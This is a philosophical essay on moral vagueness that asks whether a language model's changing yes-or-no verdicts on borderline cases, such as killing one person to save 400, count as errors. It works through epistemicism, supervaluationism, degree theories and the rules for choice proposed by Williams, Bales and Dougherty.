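People change their moral answers about as often as their answers about borderline nouns. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) presented the same moral scenarios more than once and found that participants changed an average of 10 to 18 percent of their answers to the controversial ones. That is slightly above the 4 to 13 percent rate at which models gave inconsistent verdicts on Reddit conflicts, although the cases and answer options differed. The spread around the human averages was 14 to 15 percentage points, so some participants were probably far less stable than others. Participants changed their answers more often when they responded more slowly and found the decision harder. People are also slower and less confident with borderline nouns, but a moral decision can be hard for many reasons besides vagueness.

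In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) asked participants to judge the same acts in sacrificial dilemmas, where an act harms some people in order to save others, three times, six to eight days apart. Some participants' judgments changed between rounds. In Imperfect Cognitions' *How stable are moral judgments* (2022), a blog post about the study, the researchers consider whether the judgments changed because such dilemmas are difficult by design. When they compared their results with those for other measures of moral judgment, judgments about the dilemmas were not unusually unstable. Rehren (2020), in *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, had likewise found that responses to dilemmas were about as stable as responses to the items on two moral questionnaires. It was also hard to explain the changes as people changing their minds for reasons.

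These findings count somewhat against the idea that borderline cases cause most moral reversals, because if they did, people's answers to difficult dilemmas should be less stable than their answers to ordinary questionnaire items. But questionnaires contain vague words too. The comparison in the blog post also relies on test-retest correlations, which measure how well people's first ratings predict their later ones, not whether the changes fell near a threshold. Asking the same people about a graded series of cases several times would be a more direct test.

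A moving threshold cannot explain some moral reversals. In *Moral preference reversals*, Landy, Lemli and colleagues found across six studies with 719 participants that people can reverse which of two acts they treat as more moral depending on how researchers ask for the judgment. A person who becomes stricter about what counts as permissible should still rank the two acts in the same order. These reversals are closer to the changes in models' verdicts when a question is reworded, and vagueness does not excuse them.

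### From colour words to moral words

The fact that people reverse themselves on a word does not make doing so acceptable, even for ordinary words. Hampton notes that a person may expect someone to call one man of 1.80 m tall and another of the same height not tall on the same occasion, and still regard this as unjustifiable. Raffman's theory gives speakers more freedom than that, but the freedom concerns the competent use of words. Someone who uses "blue" competently, in good light and with all the facts, can get little else wrong, but someone who uses "permissible" competently with all the facts can still get a great deal wrong. An absolutist and a utilitarian who disagree about whether it is permissible to kill one person to save a billion both understand the word, yet at least one of them is mistaken if the question has an answer.

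Sinnott-Armstrong and Rehren write in Imperfect Cognitions that lay people seem to expect moral judgments, unlike tastes, to be stable, and that philosophers assume their own moral judgments should not change without reason. The experiments suggest that people often fail to meet this expectation, but that is no reason to give it up.

Raffman's legal examples show that the demand for stability isn't limited to moral words. The boundary between a juvenile and an adult is vague, and so is the level of intelligence below which a person is ineligible for execution. If a court found a prisoner eligible on Monday and ineligible on Tuesday on the same evidence, the prisoner could fairly object, even if both findings used the words competently.

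## If a sharp but unknowable line exists, is a flip an error?

According to epistemicism, vague words have sharp but unknowable boundaries. So if a court finds the same prisoner eligible for execution on Monday and ineligible on Tuesday, one of the findings must be false. Suppose the line in the running example is at 413 lives. Then killing one person to save 412 is wrong and killing one to save 413 is permissible, but we could not have found this out through any amount of thought or research.

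Timothy Williamson, in *Reply to Yli-Vakkuri*, describes borderline cases as cases of unavoidable ignorance with a special cause. Wright (1994), in *The Epistemic Conception of Vagueness*, finds this epistemic view bizarre but grants that it offers the simplest solution to the sorites paradox. It keeps ordinary logic and makes the tolerance premise false at exactly one step. Wright asks epistemicists for a reason to believe that such sharp lines exist and an explanation of why nobody can find them.

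### Why there might be a line, and why nobody could find it

Williamson argues that denying the line leads to a contradiction. Suppose that neither the sentence "It is permissible to kill one person to save 400" nor its negation is true. The sentence is true if and only if the killing is permissible, so since the sentence is not true, the killing is not permissible. But the negation is not true either, so by the same reasoning it is not the case that the killing is not permissible, which contradicts the first result.

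Wright replies that someone who believes in truth-value gaps can accept a weaker link between a sentence and the claim that it is true, namely that whenever one is true, so is the other. When a sentence has no truth value, the claim that it is true is false, so "not permissible" doesn't follow from "not true". Wright himself thinks that borderline cases are open and compatible with either verdict, which avoids the gap. Williamson's argument therefore doesn't prove that the line exists, but it does show that denying the line requires changing the usual account of truth or logic.

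The explanation of our ignorance combines two ideas. The first is *semantic plasticity*, the sensitivity of a word's meaning to small changes in use. The boundary of "bald" depends on countless small facts about how a whole community uses the word, so if a few people had used it a little differently, the boundary would have been at a slightly different number of hairs. The second is *safety*, a condition on knowledge which says that a person knows something only if they could not easily have been wrong about it.

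Williamson distinguishes two ways in which someone who truly says "Jack is bald" could easily have been wrong. Jack might have had more hair, or the word "bald" might have had a slightly stricter meaning that made the sentence false even though his scalp was the same. Vagueness prevents knowledge in the second way. In moral cases, the full facts are usually thought to necessitate whether the act is permissible. If 413 lives are enough, they are enough in every possible situation with the same facts. So a true verdict on those facts could easily have been wrong only if its words could easily have meant something else.

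In the running example, the explanation goes like this:

1. The line is at 413, and a woman judges, correctly, that killing one to save 413 is permissible.
2. If other speakers had been very slightly stricter, "permissible" would have picked out a slightly different property, with its line at 414.
3. She would not have noticed the difference, and would have expressed her judgment in the same words.
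4. That judgment would have been false, so she could easily have been wrong, and her actual judgment is not knowledge.

When a killing would save a billion people, small changes in how people use the word "permissible" make no difference to whether it is permissible, so a person can know that it is. Borderline cases are close enough to the line for such changes to matter. Our ignorance of where the line is comes from specifically human limits. Hawthorne (2022) explains in *Moral Vagueness and Epistemicism* that the theory allows that a being with far greater powers could know where the line is, and that we could learn it from that being.

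### What follows for a yes or a no

If epistemicism is true, every run-to-run flip contains an error. When a model outputs "yes" to killing one person to save 400 on one run and "no" on the next, exactly one of the answers is false, because the line does not move between runs, even though it could easily have been somewhere else.

Always giving the same answer would remove the contradiction but would not give the model knowledge. A model that says yes to 400 on every run may be right every time, but only by luck, so a flat yes or no still asserts something no one knows. Longer reasoning won't help either. Hawthorne points out that there is little point in someone deliberating at length once they know a case is borderline, because they know they won't find the answer. They can still have a degree of confidence in each answer, worry that the act is wrong, and take precautions.

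Suppose, then, that a model's credence that killing one to save 400 is permissible is 0.7, and that this is a reasonable credence to have. If it always answers yes, it has a 70 percent chance of being right on any given run. It might seem more honest to answer yes on 70 percent of runs and no on the rest, so that the answers reflect the credence. But the chance of being right is then

0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58

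With credence c that the killing is permissible and a rate q of answering yes, the model's chance of being right is qc + (1 − q)(1 − c). The first product is the chance that the model says yes and the killing is permissible, and the second is the chance that it says no and the killing is impermissible. When c is above 0.5, the chance of being right rises with q, so always answering yes is best. When c is exactly 0.5, every rate gives a 50 percent chance of being right.

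These figures are averages over cases in which the model has the same credence. In any one case, a model that always says yes is right on every run or on none, while a model that says yes on 70 percent of runs is right on either 70 or 30 percent of them. Varying the answer therefore keeps the model from being wrong every time, but it lowers the expected number of correct answers.

The calculation also treats both kinds of error as equally bad. Let a be the loss from wrongly calling the killing permissible, and b the loss from wrongly calling it impermissible. Answering yes has the lower expected loss only if the credence that the killing is permissible is above a/(a + b). If the losses are equal, that means a credence above 0.5. If wrongly approving is three times as bad, it means a credence above 0.75, so a model with credence 0.7 should answer no. Always saying yes has an expected loss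 of 0.3 × 3 = 0.9, compared with 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 for always saying no. Saying yes on 70 percent of runs has an expected loss of 0.84. Changing a and b can change which answer is better, but mixing the two answers never does better than always giving the better one.

In the running example, a mistaken yes is arguably worse than a mistaken no. If the killing is permissible but not required, a person who follows a mistaken no does nothing wrong, even though 400 people die who could permissibly have been saved. A person who follows a mistaken yes kills someone without justification. The difference shrinks if the killing becomes required once enough lives are at stake, as some threshold deontologists think, because following a mistaken no could then also be wrong.

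Weighing credences against stakes in this way treats doubt about the line like doubt about an ordinary fact. Williams points out that an epistemicist could instead treat it as doubt about morality itself. Uncertainty is factual when, for example, someone doesn't know whether pressing a button will cause headaches or produce good food. It is normative when someone knows that Alpha will enter a virtual-reality simulation of her perfect life, but not whether that is good for her. Williams thinks factual uncertainty should affect what a person ought to do in light of their information, but normative uncertainty should not.

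Williams illustrates the difference between factual and normative uncertainty with an outcome that is worth 1 if some condition holds and 0 if it does not, in a case where the condition is borderline. An agent with credence 0.5 in each possibility can bring about this outcome or choose an alternative with an expected value of 0.8. If the uncertainty is factual, the borderline outcome has an expected value of 0.5, so the agent should choose the alternative. If the uncertainty is normative, the outcome has an expected value of either 1 or 0, and because the agent cannot know which, it cannot know which option to choose.

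Williams leans towards the factual reading but knows of no compelling argument either way. That reading suits the drunken promise to Mary, where the doubt is about whether something counts as a promise. It suits the running example less well, because every ordinary fact there is fixed and only the moral line is in doubt. If the doubt is normative and Williams is right to set such doubt aside, a credence of 0.7 has no bearing on whether to kill one person to save 400. What the person should do depends only on where the line is, which they cannot know. The figures of 70 and 58 percent hold on either reading, since they are only rates of correct answers. If Williams is right, the advice to weigh credence against stakes holds only on the factual reading, but philosophers who also apply expected value to moral uncertainty would keep it on both.

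### Does "permissible" keep its meaning when usage shifts?

The epistemicist explanation depends on step 2 above, that a slight change in usage moves the line. This is plausible for "bald" but less so for "permissible". The philosophers Terry Horgan and Mark Timmons imagined a planet, Moral Twin Earth, where people use moral words to guide their actions as we do but apply them to somewhat different acts. Intuitively, the inhabitants disagree with us about what is right, whereas people who used "bald" a little differently would just mean something slightly different by it.

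Schoenfield gives an example with a smaller difference of the same kind. Darryl is watching his two-year-old daughter in a park. It is permissible for him to look away for one second but not for five minutes, and everyone in his community agrees that 50 seconds is too long. In a second community, called Liberal, everyone unhesitatingly calls 50 seconds permissible. If the meaning of "permissible" shifts with usage, what each community says is true, and they don't actually disagree. But if they do disagree about how long a parent may look away, the word means the same thing in both communities.

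If the meaning stays the same when usage changes slightly, the line stays at 413. The woman who correctly judged that 413 lives are enough then couldn't easily have been wrong in the way Williamson describes. Epistemicists would need another explanation of why she doesn't know, and another way to distinguish vagueness from ordinary ignorance, such as our ignorance of how many stars there are.

Schoenfield argues that this is a serious problem for a robust moral realist, who believes that moral truths are necessary and that moral properties belong to the deep structure of the world, independently of how anyone thinks about them. Suppose first that the meaning of "permissible" does shift with usage. Cheryl and her partner are agonising over whether an abortion at 150 days would be permissible. A linguistic anthropologist gives them survey data on how their community uses the word. The couple,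 who are expert philosophers of language, work through the data and conclude that the abortion is permissible. This would be a reasonable way to decide whether someone is bald, but it seems an absurd way to settle a moral question.

Now suppose that the meaning is stable. Something must keep it stable, perhaps a property so fundamental that the word refers to it even when usage varies, much as "orangutan" refers to a natural kind. If there is only one such property, "permissible" is precise and there is no moral vagueness to explain. If there are several equally good ones, usage might determine which one the word refers to, but then the meaning shifts with usage after all. If usage cannot determine this, the word would remain vague even if all speakers agreed about every case, so the vagueness would not come from how they use it.

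Schoenfield concludes that if robust realism is true and moral words are vague, the vagueness is in the world. It would remain even for speakers of a perfect language who knew everything, so there would be no hidden line for a flip to cross. Schoenfield argues by eliminating the alternatives and does not answer the well-known objections to vagueness in the world. A reader who rejects that idea could give up robust realism or deny that moral words are vague.

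### Two replies to the anthropologist

Hawthorne answers that the anthropologist could not settle Cheryl's question even if epistemicism were true. The meaning of "permissible" depends on usage and environment, but it doesn't follow that anyone can work it out from the data, and Williamson thinks there is no method for doing so. Even a complete description of usage would leave open whether "permissible" applies to an abortion at 150 days, and the claim connecting the description to the answer would itself be borderline. Hawthorne adds that knowing which property a word picks out is different from knowing which acts have that property. A superbeing that knew exactly how usage and environment fix meaning could tell Cheryl the answer, and Hawthorne thinks she would then be right to regard the question as settled.

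This reply seems to answer the claim that surveys could resolve moral dilemmas, but it doesn't show that the meaning of "permissible" shifts. Hawthorne considers the possibility that the meaning stays fixed because the word refers to a single privileged property. In that case, he argues, "permissible" is not vague in Williamson's sense, and our ignorance of the line is "plain old ignorance", like our inability to judge a rod's length by eye to the nearest nanometre. We may be similarly unable to tell whether certain creatures are conscious, even if there is a definite answer.

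We might be ignorant of the line because the word could easily have meant something else, or because we cannot detect the property it refers to. Either way, if a line exists, one of two opposite answers about 400 lives is false. The stability objection therefore threatens the epistemicist explanation of ignorance more than the conclusion that a flip contains an error. Which explanation is right matters more for deliberation. If the ignorance is ordinary, a better moral argument might reveal more about where the line is, so it could be worth reasoning for longer.

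Another objection is that moral facts must be able to guide action, so none can be unknowable. Dougherty asks how many cents a person must spend on a taxi to keep a promise to be punctual, and finds it hard to imagine that we could know an exact minimum. Hawthorne replies that an unknowable moral truth follows by ordinary logic from claims the objectors accept: the verdicts at the two ends of a graded series, and that nobody can know where the verdict changes between them. Anyone who denies that such truths exist must reject one of those claims or change the logic. An unknown fact can still help guide action, since a person can take precautions against the chance that an act is wrong.

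Wen also rejects the anthropologist argument but, without adopting epistemicism, defends the view that the reference of "permissible" shifts. Speakers influence what a word refers to without controlling it, much as people contribute to global warming but cannot decide how far temperatures will rise. Wen borrows the mechanism from the philosopher Gareth Evans, who discussed how "Madagascar" came to refer to the island after first referring to part of the African mainland. Speakers associate a word with descriptions, and when enough speakers add new ones, the dominant descriptions can come to fit something else. In the same way, people who call killing one to save 1,000 permissible could help change what "permissible" refers to, but they cannot predict when the change will happen or what it will be.

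Unlike Hawthorne, Wen holds that borderline verdicts are neither true nor false, so a superbeing would have no hidden answer to report. The account shows that moral questions need not be settled by surveys even if the meanings of moral words shift. It may not explain the apparent disagreement with Liberal, since two communities whose words have come to refer to different things would still be talking past each other. A shift of this kind also could not explain a run-to-run flip. The reference of "Madagascar" changed over a long period and across a whole community, while a model can reverse its verdict within minutes, with no relevant change in how anyone uses the word.

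### A small mistake or a grave one?

Even if one of two opposite verdicts is always wrong, it might not be very wrong. Constantinescu objects to epistemicism that if one more nanosecond of inattention can make Darryl's behaviour impermissible, he would deserve blame in one case and praise in an almost identical one, which seems unjust. Hawthorne traces the objection to three claims that cannot all be true:

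- Permissible and impermissible acts call for very different reactions.
- Some permissible and impermissible acts are almost identical.
- Almost identical acts call for almost identical reactions.

Given ordinary logic, anyone who agrees that looking away for one second is permissible and for five minutes is not has to accept the second claim, so the choice is between the other two. Hawthorne turns this into a question about continuity, asking whether the admiration Darryl deserves falls smoothly as he looks away for longer or drops suddenly at the line.

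One of Hawthorne's examples is a homeowner who has always wanted a fantastic kitchen and gradually improves an ordinary one. At some point, a tiny bit of extra sparkle makes it fantastic. It would be odd to insist that the owner's pride should have jumped at that moment, even though a fantastic kitchen was the goal. Hawthorne finds a jump similarly implausible in the growing shame of parents whose child slowly becomes evil.

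Semantic plasticity gives some support to the slope. If "permissible" could just as easily have had its line at 412 or 414, there is nothing special about 413, and it would be surprising if the blame a killer deserved changed sharply there. If the word refers to a privileged property, a cliff is more natural. Hawthorne leans towards slopes without claiming to have refuted cliffs, and argues that even a cliff need not be high, because Darryl doesn't know which side of the limit he is on when he is close to it. Staying just within the limit without knowing it is hardly admirable, and unknowingly going just over it is less bad than knowingly doing wrong.

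Each step in the running example adds a whole life, which is not a tiny difference in itself, but when 412 lives already weigh in favour of the killing, one more changes the balance only slightly. If wrongness falls gradually as the number saved rises, killing one to save 412 is only slightly wrong, and a model that approves it makes a small moral mistake, whereas approving the killing to save five would be a grave one. If wrongness drops sharply at 413, the mistake at 412 is more serious, because killing one to save 412 wrongs the victim in a way that killing one to save 413 would not.

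Nobody can tell from the verdict alone whether a model has made a small mistake or a large one. If a model has credence 0.7 that killing one to save 400 is permissible, the remaining 0.3 covers the possibilities that the threshold is 413 and that it is 5,000. If it is 5,000, approving the killing to save 400 is more than a slight mistake, even if wrongness decreases gradually as the number saved approaches the threshold.

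## If nothing settles a borderline case, is either verdict permissible?

Indeterminists deny that there is a hidden line at 413 or any other number. On their view, nothing settles whether 400 lives are enough to justify killing one person. If a model answers "yes" on one run and "no" on the next, one or both answers could still be a mistake. Indeterminists disagree about whether people may give either answer in such a case, whether both answers are improper, or whether one is still preferable. This is partly because they disagree about what truth is in a borderline case.

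### Sharpenings and truth

A sharpening is a way of making "permissible" precise. In the running example, each sharpening puts the threshold at an exact number. A sharpening is admissible only if it respects the clear cases, so no admissible sharpening allows killing one person to save five. Suppose for simplicity that there are 1,000 admissible sharpenings, one for each whole-number threshold from 101 to 1,100. Killing one to save 400 is then permissible on the 300 sharpenings with a threshold of 400 or lower, and impermissible on the other 700. A claim is determinate if all the admissible sharpenings agree on it. It is therefore determinate that killing one to save 50 is impermissible, but indeterminate whether killing one to save 400 is permissible.

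Sharpenings handle the sorites paradox much as Raffman's ranges of application do. Each sharpening has an exact cut-off, so the tolerance premise is false on all of them. But the cut-off differs between sharpenings, so no particular number is determinately the threshold. This may be why people find each proposed line implausible even though they accept the verdicts at both ends of the series.

Williams points out that several rival theories can use the same sharpenings and differ only in how they define truth:

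| View | When a sentence is true | "Killing one to save 400 is permissible" |
|---|---|---|
| Gaps | When it holds on every sharpening | Neither true nor false |
| Gluts | When it holds on at least one sharpening | Both true and false |
| Degrees | To a degree equal to the share of sharpenings on which it holds | True to degree 0.3 |
| Classical supervaluationism | When it holds on the one correct sharpening | True or false, but it is indeterminate which |

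The philosopher Derek Parfit suggested a gap view of some moral questions. He went further than the table, because he would not assume that a borderline man must either be bald or not be bald. Classical supervaluationists keep that assumption, and their view can sound like epistemicism because both hold that one threshold is correct. But epistemicists think a fact we cannot know settles which one, while classical supervaluationists think nothing settles it, so even what an all-knowing being would believe about 400 is indeterminate.

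The definitions lead to different advice about what to believe. Williams argues that a gap theorist should have no confidence in "yes" or in "no", because neither is true. A glut theorist should be fully confident in both. A degree theorist should have confidence of 0.3 in "yes" and 0.7 in "no". On the classical view, it is indeterminate which answer one ought to believe.

### Does indeterminacy leave people free to choose?

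Constantinescu argues that it is inappropriate to settle borderline moral cases by stipulation, as people might be free to do if moral vagueness were only a matter of language leaving those cases undecided. Constantinescu suggests that ambivalence is often the right attitude, at least for a while, because the considerations on both sides are legitimate. Dougherty compares a reddish-orange patch with a nineteen-week foetus. Someone who learns that linguistic conventions leave open whether the patch is "red" has nothing more to find out, but learning the same about "permissible" doesn't tell them whether they may destroy the foetus.

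Gamester (2025), in *Expressivism and Moral Vagueness*, starts instead from expressivism, the view that moral sentences express practical attitudes such as disapproval. For Gamester, someone who thinks a moral question is indeterminate thinks that the non-moral facts do not warrant an answer either way. This is compatible with both answers being permissible but does not entail it. Determining whether they are also requires an account of how people should act when it is indeterminate what they ought to do.

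### Rules that avoid the problem

Williams distinguishes what a person objectively ought to do, which depends on all the facts, from what they ought to do in a sense that gives them usable advice. In a borderline case, the person knows the relevant facts and still has no settled answer to the objective question, but they have to do something.

The wording of a moral rule can sometimes remove the difficulty. Williams gives the example of a bower bird, which loves blue things, and supposes that the value of an outcome is the number of blue things in it. Pecking right would add one blue object to the world, while pecking left would add two that are borderline blue. Under this rule, it is indeterminate whether pecking left adds two blue things or none, and therefore which way the bird should peck.

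A rule that counts the objects for which "this is blue" is *true* gives a definite result. For the gap theorist, pecking left adds nothing to the count, so the bird should peck right, whereas for the glut theorist it adds two, so the bird should peck left. A degree theorist can add up the degrees of blueness. Two objects that are blue to degree 0.6 add 1.2, which is more than the 1 that a fully blue object adds, while two at degree 0.4 add only 0.8.

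In the same way, a gap theorist can distinguish a ban on breaking promises from a ban on its being true that one breaks a promise. Only the first leaves borderline cases open. But Williams thinks this strategy does not extend naturally to cases where the difficulty is weighing different kinds of value. The running example is such a case, because it requires weighing a prohibition on killing against the number of lives saved.

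### Killing or refusing

Suppose killing becomes mandatory, not just permissible, once enough lives are at stake, as Moore's version of threshold deontology allows. Then on each sharpening, either killing or refusing to kill is permissible, but not both. With 400 lives at stake, killing is permissible on 300 sharpenings and refusing to kill on the other 700.

Williams considers two rules that a gap theorist could adopt. The first allows an act only if it is true that the act is permissible. That isn't true of killing or of refusing, so the first rule forbids both. The second forbids an act only if it is true that the act is impermissible. That isn't true of either option, so the second rule allows both. For a glut theorist, the first rule allows both options and the second forbids both, because it is true that each option is permissible and also true that it is impermissible.

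Advice should be something a person can follow, and someone who must either kill or refuse can follow "do either" but not "do neither". Williams therefore thinks that gap theorists and glut theorists should both adopt the rule that allows either option, even though they disagree about truth.

The degree theorist's natural rule is to choose the option that is permissible to the highest degree. At 400, refusing is permissible to degree 0.7 and killing to degree 0.3, so the person must refuse. The rule allows both options only at 600, where they tie at 0.5. At 599 the person must refuse, and at 601 they must kill. If the degrees are this exact, the view avoids a sharp line in what is permissible but creates one in what it advises.

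This doesn't fit how people experience hard choices. The philosopher Ruth Chang argues that someone torn between giving to a homeless charity and an arts charity would still be torn if one of them received an extra penny, whereas a penny would break an exact tie. Williams uses this point to argue against treating some kinds of indeterminacy as ordinary uncertainty with exact credences, but it also seems to count against exact degrees of truth.

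Williams also notes that choosing the option most likely to be permissible is known to be bad advice under ordinary uncertainty. Suppose a doctor can prescribe one of three drugs. The first is sure to relieve most of a patient's illness. One of the other two would cure the patient completely and the other would be fatal, but the doctor does not know which is which. The doctor should prescribe the first drug, even though it is certainly not the best of the three. The degree theorist's rule has a similar defect, because it ignores how bad each option would be on the sharpenings that forbid it.

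### The spoon and the fork

Despite these problems, Williams rates the degree view above the gap and glut views because of how the three views handle another choice. You have promised to bring the bower bird something blue, and your only options are a blue plastic spoon and a greenish-blue plastic fork. Bringing the spoon would clearly keep your promise, but it is indeterminate whether bringing the fork would. Surely you should bring the spoon.

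The rules that gap and glut theorists have just adopted do not explain why. The gap theorist's rule allows both the fork and the spoon, because it is not true that bringing the fork is impermissible. The glut theorist's rule also allows both, because it is true that bringing the fork is permissible (and also true that it isn't). Their other rules correctly exclude the fork here, but fail when the choice is between the fork and a clearly red knife. The fork is then the better choice, but these rules exclude both.

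| Theory and rule | Kill or refuse, at 400 | Spoon or fork | Fork or red knife |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaps: avoid what is truly impermissible | Either | Either | Fork |
| Gluts: do what is truly permissible | Either | Either | Fork |
| Gaps: do only what is truly permissible | Neither | Spoon | Neither |
| Gluts: avoid what is truly impermissible | Neither | Spoon | Neither |
| Degrees: do what is permissible to the highest degree | Refuse | Spoon | Fork |

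Only the degree view gets both the spoon and the knife cases right. It does so by ranking the options, so it rarely permits choosing freely between two borderline ones.

### Immunity from neutral criticism

Williams's own proposal builds on classical supervaluationism. A person may choose an act if and only if it is not determinately impermissible, which means that at least one sharpening permits it. At 400, the rule allows both killing and refusing. It also allows both the spoon and the fork, so it appears no better than the rules of the gap and glut theorists.

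Williams thinks the view that either verdict is permissible has a better justification. Suppose you vote for Mary after the borderline promise at the party. A critic who says you did what you objectively ought not to have done has to claim that you ought to have voted for Fred. Nothing settles whether you ought to have, so the critic has also made a groundless judgment call, in the opposite direction. Someone who takes no side on that question has no basis for the criticism.

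Gap and glut theorists can't use this defence. A gap theorist who kills one to save 400 rejects the claim that the killing is permissible, and a glut theorist who does so accepts that it is impermissible. In either case, a critic can object on grounds that the person already accepts.

Someone who acts on Williams's rule decides whether the promise counted, rather than just picking an option at random. In doing so, they form a belief as well as an intention and, Williams argues, a commitment about later cases. The belief has no more support than its opposite. The philosophers Cian Dorr and Michael Caie hold that when a question is indeterminate, a person's belief about it should be too, so a firm "yes" would be inappropriate. Williams replies that if it is indeterminate whether the firm belief is accurate, Dorr and Caie still have to explain why holding it is determinately wrong.

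Even when the act can't be criticized, Williams finds a fault in the person. Once you have decided that you did promise Mary your vote, you must think that voting for Fred would have been wrong. Yet the way you reached that decision could just as easily have led you to vote for Fred. You must therefore think you did the right thing by an unreliable method. Williams counts this as a vice in the agent, not a defect in the act, much as an unreliable coffee machine can still make a great cup of coffee.

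This is how Williams explains why a moral agent brings the spoon. Both objects are allowed, but bringing the spoon is the only reliable way to do something permissible. If the choice is between the fork and the red knife, the agent brings the fork, with some unease, because doing the right thing unreliably is better than certainly doing wrong. The explanation gets the choices right, but it may misplace the fault. Bringing the fork when the spoon is within reach seems to be a bad choice, not just an acceptable choice that shows a weakness of character.

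### A borderline option that a neutral critic can reject

Bales (2017), in *Indeterminate permissibility and choiceworthy options*, states Williams's view as a rule that includes the preference for the spoon. If some options are determinately permissible, only those are worth choosing. Otherwise, every option that is permissible on some sharpening is worth choosing. Bales then gives a counterexample about what it is rational for a person to choose, given what she wants.

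Alice is about to enter a cabinet, and it is indeterminate whether the person who comes out will be Alice. She can arrange for that person to receive $20,000, receive $1, or watch Alice's brother Bob receive $100,000. Alice wants money for herself. She hates Bob, but if she has to watch him receive money, she values it as much as her own out of family feeling. She does not care how much money strangers have.

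If the person who comes out is Alice, the gift to Bob is best, the $20,000 is second and the $1 is worst. If it is someone else, the $20,000 and the $1 are equally good, because Alice doesn't care about either, and the gift to Bob is worst. No option is best on both sharpenings, but the $1 is among the best on one, so the rule counts it as worth choosing. Yet choosing it would be absurd, since the $20,000 is never worse and on one sharpening is much better. A critic can point this out without taking a side on whether Alice survives, so a choice can satisfy the rule and still be open to neutral criticism.

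Bales's more modest repair adds that an indeterminately permissible option is worth choosing only if no alternative is at least as good on every sharpening and better on some. This doesn't affect a choice between two borderline options, such as killing to save 400 or refusing to kill. Each is better than the other on some sharpenings, so either is still permissible on Williams's view.

The other repair is closer to the doctor's reasoning. It gives each option a value on each sharpening, adds up the values, and recommends the option with the highest total. At 400, this gives the same result as weighing the stakes with a credence of 0.3 that the killing is required, so killing is better only if wrongly refusing is more than about 2.3 times as bad as wrongly killing. This rule allows either choice only if the totals are equal. Bales does not decide between the two repairs, which leaves open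 whether people should treat indeterminacy as permission to choose or weigh it like uncertainty.

### Arbitrary choices that affect other people

Dougherty (2016), in *Moral Indeterminacy, Normative Powers and Convention*, explains why arbitrary moral choices are more troubling than a donkey's arbitrary choice between two equally good bales of hay. People who respect those they harm want to be able to give them a reason for the choice, but in a borderline case the reasons don't settle which option to choose. The person choosing can defend the decision to pick arbitrarily, but cannot explain to the victim why the pick went against him. The choice may also be secretly biased. Dougherty suggests that this is why people often prefer to toss a coin, since everyone can see that the toss is impartial.

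Dougherty also doubts that such a choice leaves everyone free of blame. If a noisy party goes on so late that it is a borderline case of wronging the neighbours, it seems inappropriate for the host to feel fully guilty or entirely innocent, and the neighbours' resentment should be similarly ambivalent. It is unpleasant to feel this way or to be resented this way, so even a conscientious person may suffer for an act that was not determinately wrong.

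Sometimes the people affected can remove the indeterminacy by waiving their claims. If the residents unanimously agree that parties may be noisy until midnight, a party that ends at 11.30 becomes clearly permissible. This works only if the people who hold the claims can waive them and have done so. In the running example, the 400 cannot waive the victim's claim not to be killed, and the victim has not agreed to die.

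### One answer from a model

Suppose a user asks a model, once and in a new session, whether it is permissible to kill one person to save 400, and insists on a yes or a no. If the model aims to give the correct answer, then on the classical view it is indeterminate which answer achieves that aim. Neither answer is determinately wrong, so Williams's rule permits both. Anyone who calls the "yes" a mistake must claim that 400 lives are too few, which takes a side on the borderline question. With the 1,000 sharpenings imagined above, the rule permits either answer for every number from 101 to 1,099. It does not permit a "yes" to killing one to save five, which is wrong on every sharpening.

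The other theories do not all agree, because a rule for acting may differ from a rule for answering. On the gap view, a person may either kill or refuse, but "yes" and "no" are both untrue, so a model that should say only what is true should give neither answer. On the glut view, both answers are true. On the degree view, "no" is the better answer at 400 and "yes" at 900. Indeterminism alone therefore does not make both verdicts permissible for a model.

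Where both answers are permitted, the way the model reaches one can still be faulty. If it says yes in 55 percent of runs, then judged by any "yes" it gives, its answers in the other 45 percent are wrong. This is the unreliability that Williams describes. Unlike with Dougherty's coin toss, the user cannot see that the random draw of tokens is impartial. The probabilities come from training and can shift with the wording of the question, so the answer may favour one side for reasons unrelated to the lives at stake.

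If the user will also accept "this is a borderline case" as an answer, the model's choice resembles the one between the spoon and the fork. If the case is clearly borderline, this answer is correct whichever sharpening is the right one, while "yes" and "no" are each correct only on some, so a reliable adviser would say that the case is borderline. But the boundary between clear and borderline cases is itself vague, and Dougherty points out that people will often be unable to tell which kind of case they face.

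In the cases so far, killing is mandatory whenever it is permissible. If killing is never mandatory, a person deciding whether to kill one to save 400 has a clearly permissible option, because refusing is permissible on every sharpening, while killing is permissible only on some. Williams holds that a moral agent would then refuse. "Yes" could be an allowed answer to "Is it permissible?" even though "refuse" is the better answer to "What should I do?"

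Bales also argues that a determinately permissible option always beats a borderline one, but this argument relies on the assumption that an option is permissible only if no alternative is better. Many people reject that assumption for acts that are heroic or save many lives, because they think such an act can be better than its alternatives without being required. If killing is the better option on the 300 sharpenings that permit it, refusing is not at least as good as killing on all sharpenings, so Bales's modest rule would still allow the killing.

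## Must verdicts on a graded series be monotonic?

Williams's rule allows either answer to a single borderline question. Suppose that killing one person to save 40 and killing one to save 60 are both borderline cases, and a model answers "yes" at 40 and "no" at 60. Each answer is defensible on its own, but together they are an order reversal.

Fine (1975), in *Vagueness, Truth and Logic*, explains how two claims can each be unsettled while their combination is not. A coloured blob might lie on the border between pink and red and also be a borderline case of "small". The sentence "the blob is pink and small" is then unsettled, because it is true on some sharpenings, or ways of making the words precise, and false on others. But "the blob is pink and red" is false on every sharpening, although each half is true on some, because drawing the line so that the blob is pink puts it outside "red".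 A word's zone of borderline cases is its penumbra, and Fine calls a logical relation that holds between borderline claims on every sharpening a *penumbral connection*.

Larger sets of claims can be connected too. In another of Fine's examples, several pretenders to a throne are all borderline cases of the rightful monarch. Each has some claim to the throne, but it is false that all of them are the rightful monarch, since only one person can be.

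### Forty and sixty

The verdicts at 40 and 60 have a penumbral connection, because anyone who sets the threshold low enough for 40 lives to be enough has also made 60 enough. Suppose there are three admissible sharpenings, with thresholds at 20, 50 and 100 lives:

| Claim | Threshold 20 | Threshold 50 | Threshold 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes at 40 | True | False | False |
| No at 60 | False | False | True |
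| Yes at 40 and no at 60 | False | False | False |
| No at 40 and yes at 60 | False | True | False |
| If yes at 40, then yes at 60 | True | True | True |

"Yes at 40" and "no at 60" are each true on some sharpening, but no sharpening makes both true. Adding sharpenings would not help, because one that made both true would need a threshold that is at or below 40 and also above 60.

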